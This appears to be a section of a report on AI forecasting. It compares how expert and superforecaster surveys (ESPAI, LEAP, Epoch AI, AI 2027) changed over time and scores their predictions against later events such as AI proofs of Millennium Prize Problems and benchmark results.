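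## Comparing surveys over time and checking them against events

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. A date can move like this because people changed their minds, because different people answered, or both. Some surveys are old enough to check against later events, and most of their forecasts of AI's abilities have turned out too slow.

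### Changed minds or changed respondents?

Suppose a survey reaches 50 engineers who all expect a technology in 2040 and 50 physicists who all expect it in 2060. The average forecast is 2050. If both groups' views stay the same but the next survey reaches 80 engineers and 20 physicists, the average moves to 2044.

ESPAI grew from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, but the new venues can't explain a 13-year shift in forecasts, because their authors' forecasts differed from those of the original venues by only about three months. Even if the share of respondents with a first degree from Asia had risen from 0% to 100%, their earlier dates would account for only about 11 of the 13 years.

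The people publishing at the same venues also change from year to year, and newcomers may expect faster progress than the people they replace. But if newcomers made up a quarter of respondents and the result were a simple average, their dates would have to be 52 years earlier than those of the people they replaced to move the result by 13 years. It is much more likely that researchers changed their minds. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and Grace and colleagues found that the shift among respondents who were asked for dates was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

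It also helps to look at how long respondents expected to wait:

| ESPAI round | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

The date forecast by ESPAI's respondents hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving only two years earlier. Because six years had passed, their expected wait fell by eight years. Someone who answered "in 45 years" both times would have moved their date six years later.

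The nearer milestones moved much less than HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with the first survey in 2016, however, 15 of its 18 tasks now had later dates. The claim that experts keep bringing their forecasts forward is therefore true for some milestones and starting years but not others.

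### Asking the same people twice

The surest way to remove the effect of changing respondents is to ask the same people again. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers.

For those 49, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened their expected wait from 46 years to 57. A fresh sample of authors gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for everyone in 2016. The matched group seems to show researchers losing confidence in fast progress, but the fresh sample seems to show no change.

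Neither result settles the question. The 14-year move wasn't statistically significant, because 49 people is a small group for answers that vary by decades. The fresh sample was given an easier definition of HLMI, which could have hidden a real move towards later dates. Matching also removes only the changes caused by new people joining, not those caused by people dropping out. Of those who didn't reply in 2019, 29% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates in 2016, so losing more of them may be why the matched group started with slightly later dates than the full sample.

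The fresh sample did expect some nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. It gave an even chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey, but its forecast for HLMI was no earlier than the 2016 one.

LEAP has a larger matched group. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

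| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Participants changed their minds, and this halved the gap between the groups. The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. Two separate samples would have shown only the small net rise, which a reader might have mistaken for a small rise in everyone's forecast.

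Answering questions about AI every month may change how members of a matched panel think about it. They may read more news, or feel they ought to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Organisers can check for this by asking a fresh sample the same question at the same time. If the two groups agree, taking part probably hasn't changed the panel's views.

ESPAI could also survey some of the same people again, but it would have to plan for it. If half of the 738 respondents from 2022 had published again in time for the next survey, and 15% of those had replied, only about 55 people would have answered both. Since ESPAI assigns questions at random, many of them would have received a different question, or a different form of the same question, the second time. Returning respondents should get the same questions in the same form as before.

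### A mathematics problem that arrived 28 years early

The 2024 ESPAI is the latest round AI Impacts has published, and one of its forecasts has already failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The 2023 forecast was slightly earlier, at 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

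AI took less than two years to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd writes that it did so in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, a proof found with AI settled another of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

LEAP's experts had been less far off. Their median forecast was a 20.4% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030, 20.5%.

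However, a correct proof isn't enough to settle LEAP's question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the interview that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, must also recognise the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. On this reading, a proof from 2026 can't count by the end of 2027. It can count by the end of 2030 if it is published by the end of 2028 and the institute acts promptly, which is far from certain. The Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved before AI, was recognised seven years after publication.

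Mayland had therefore put the chance at just 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast will probably be right, for reasons unrelated to AI's mathematical ability. He suspected that the same rules had lowered other people's forecasts. If so, the experts' 20.4% understates how likely they thought a proof was, by an unknown amount. Asking whether a computer-checked proof exists would have been a more direct test of AI.

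### What one event shows about a 10% forecast

Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance that AI would produce a correct proof by the end of 2027, and it did. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Similarly, the 2016 ESPAI gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and 2025 passed without it, as should happen nine times out of ten.

A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better:

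| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If an event happens, that is four-to-one evidence in favour of a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance over one who gave it 10%. A reader who had been 90% sure that the 10% forecaster had the better view should now be about 69% sure. That is a substantial change, but the reader should still favour the 10% forecaster.

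More forecasts make a stronger test. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about two should happen. If the forecasts were sound, five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so five would be a good reason to think the forecaster was too sceptical. This calculation only works if the events are unrelated. If the same new model solves twenty mathematical problems, that is closer to one surprise than to twenty. The deadlines in LEAP's question are also linked, because a prize awarded in 2029 would settle the forecasts for both 2030 and 2040.

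Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". That is harsher than one event justifies, and if he was answering LEAP's question, his forecast may still turn out to be good under the prize rules. The case against the forecasters as a group is stronger, because many of their forecasts missed in the same direction.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, can be checked sooner than forecasts about prizes. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, matching the median LEAP expert's forecast for the end of 2030, and Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. The two scores may refer to different sets of problems, since the benchmark changes each quarter, but even the lower one came about five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

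The minority who expected faster progress was more accurate here. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above average but still much too low.

One reader of the institute's post noted that the hardest section had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. The 14% that experts expected for 2026 is about two problems, and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. Going from that combined three to five is a real improvement, but less dramatic than it looks from the scores.

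LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon were closer. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a human would need to do it. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

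That was just short of the experts' median, with more than seven months to go. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. Panellists also gave dates for an even chance of 8-hour tasks. For this question, the superforecasters gave an earlier date (2028) than the experts (2030), and the public said 2037.

### ESPAI milestones

ESPAI counts a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. This makes it easier to prove a forecast too late than too early. A milestone that AI has reached was clearly feasible by then, and perhaps well before, but one that AI hasn't reached may be infeasible or may just not have been tried.

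Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model by training it further) on its own. RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine learning research, includes a task of this kind. By the end of 2025, the best AI averaged 1.13 on five of the benchmark's seven problems, where 1 is the level of human experts. The average doesn't show that the AI succeeded at every task, but AI seems to have reached this milestone at least two years before the forecast date.

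In 2023, respondents placed only a few tasks more than ten years away, including proving publishable mathematical theorems. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so the forecast was at least seven years too slow.

Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for replacing truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for replacing AI researchers. Seven years of experience may have convinced researchers that the first forecasts for the other three jobs were too early.

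### Wider scorecards

The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report scored forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The questions ranged from bioweapons to renewable energy. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI's progress on the benchmarks.

An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. The superforecasters' proven skill on geopolitical questions apparently didn't fully carry over to AI.

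The picture changes with forecasters who expect rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group, scored the answers of 421 people who had predicted what would happen in 2025. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. These were their medians:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
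|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

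They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, but expected too little progress on two others and too much on one. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14 billion from the outdated figure and $19 billion from the correct one, both well below the actual $30.4 billion.

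The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to conclude much about skill, but they show that forecasting benchmarks well didn't guarantee the same for risk.

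Todd's comparison covers about 18 months up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, followed by AI experts, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. By his reckoning, a reader would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. For example, at the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's AI, rather than Google DeepMind's, solved one about 20 months later.

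Todd took part in the contest he is scoring, and he chose which forecasts to include. Leaders also make many loose statements, so the ranking depends on which ones count as predictions. But the numbers he cites mostly support him. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

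### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of rapid progress have also failed. In Michie's 1972 poll, 18 of the computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years, but it had not arrived by 1992. A forecaster who always expects rapid progress will be accurate only in some periods.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more recent case. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and makes numerical predictions along the way. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. Revenue was one of the few measures that grew slightly faster than predicted.

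The 65% depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the main figure to about 75% with later data.

In February 2026, the amount AI was speeding up AI research was one of the measures behind the scenario, but by November it was ahead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is rough, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate considered unsurprising, but it still changed the forecasters' minds. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance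 that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By the time of the update, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

### Do near milestones say anything about distant dates?

Epoch AI's results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

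This happens partly because people can agree about how AI will score on a benchmark but disagree about what the score means. Two experts might both have expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. One thinks that such scores lead quickly to machines that can do every job, and expects HLMI in 2032. The other thinks that jobs depend on abilities the benchmark doesn't test, and expects it in 2065. The actual score was 40.7%, so both forecast the benchmark well, but this doesn't show whose HLMI date is more likely to be right.

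Near milestones are informative when experts disagree about them and about the distant date for the same reason. Two such experts could name something that one expects by 2028 and the other doesn't, such as AI running a small company for a month without help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, and organisers could choose questions that divide experts in this way. The answers would still not account for whatever slows progress later, such as a chip shortage or a change in the law.

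The recent misses are good evidence against HLMI forecasts that depended on slow progress in mathematics or programming. Someone who put HLMI in 2060 because they expected AI to need decades to prove important theorems should now give an earlier date. The misses give much less reason to change a forecast based on the difficulty of building capable robots.

AI benchmarks are relevant to brain emulation dates only to the extent that AI can speed up neuroscience. The neuroscientists' earliest even-odds date, for a roundworm, is two decades away, so their survey can't be scored for a long time. It could have included questions about nearer dates, such as what share of a worm's neurons researchers will record at once by 2028, or how much of a mouse's brain they will have mapped by 2030. A neuroscientist who answered these accurately would have shown some sense of how fast the necessary tools improve,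 but not of whether a complete map is enough to reproduce a memory.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in *Nature* for identifying beforehand when a minority is right. Like the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec had devised earlier, it collects people's own answers and their predictions of everyone else's. It then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most respondents rejected it.

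Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The other 35 know about Harrisburg, but they also know that it is an easy mistake to make, so they expect 70% to say yes:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share |
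|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 83% |
| No | 35% | 17% |

"No" is twice as common as the group predicted, so the method correctly picks it. The method works because people who know the answer also understand why others get it wrong, while people who are wrong don't realize there is a catch.

Questions about the future rarely divide people like this. Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. A minority that expects it by 2035 may have seen evidence that others missed or may just be more excitable, and in either case its members could expect to be outnumbered.

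The method also fails if people misjudge their peers for some other reason. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict their own group's median answer to a question about when digital minds will exist. AI research and policy experts predicted 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. Researchers who study digital minds also guessed too low, at 42% against 50.5%, though that gap could be due to chance. In a group like the AI experts, high probabilities would be surprisingly popular whether or not they were right, because people overestimated their colleagues' scepticism.

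Survey organisers could test whether the method helps with AI forecasts by using it on questions that will soon have answers. For example, LEAP's panellists could say whether a benchmark score will pass 50% within a year and predict what share of the panel will say yes. After a few dozen unrelated questions, the organisers could compare the surprisingly popular answers with the majority's. If the surprisingly popular answers were right more often, there would be more reason to examine a minority's view of HLMI, though the method would still be untested on anything decades away.
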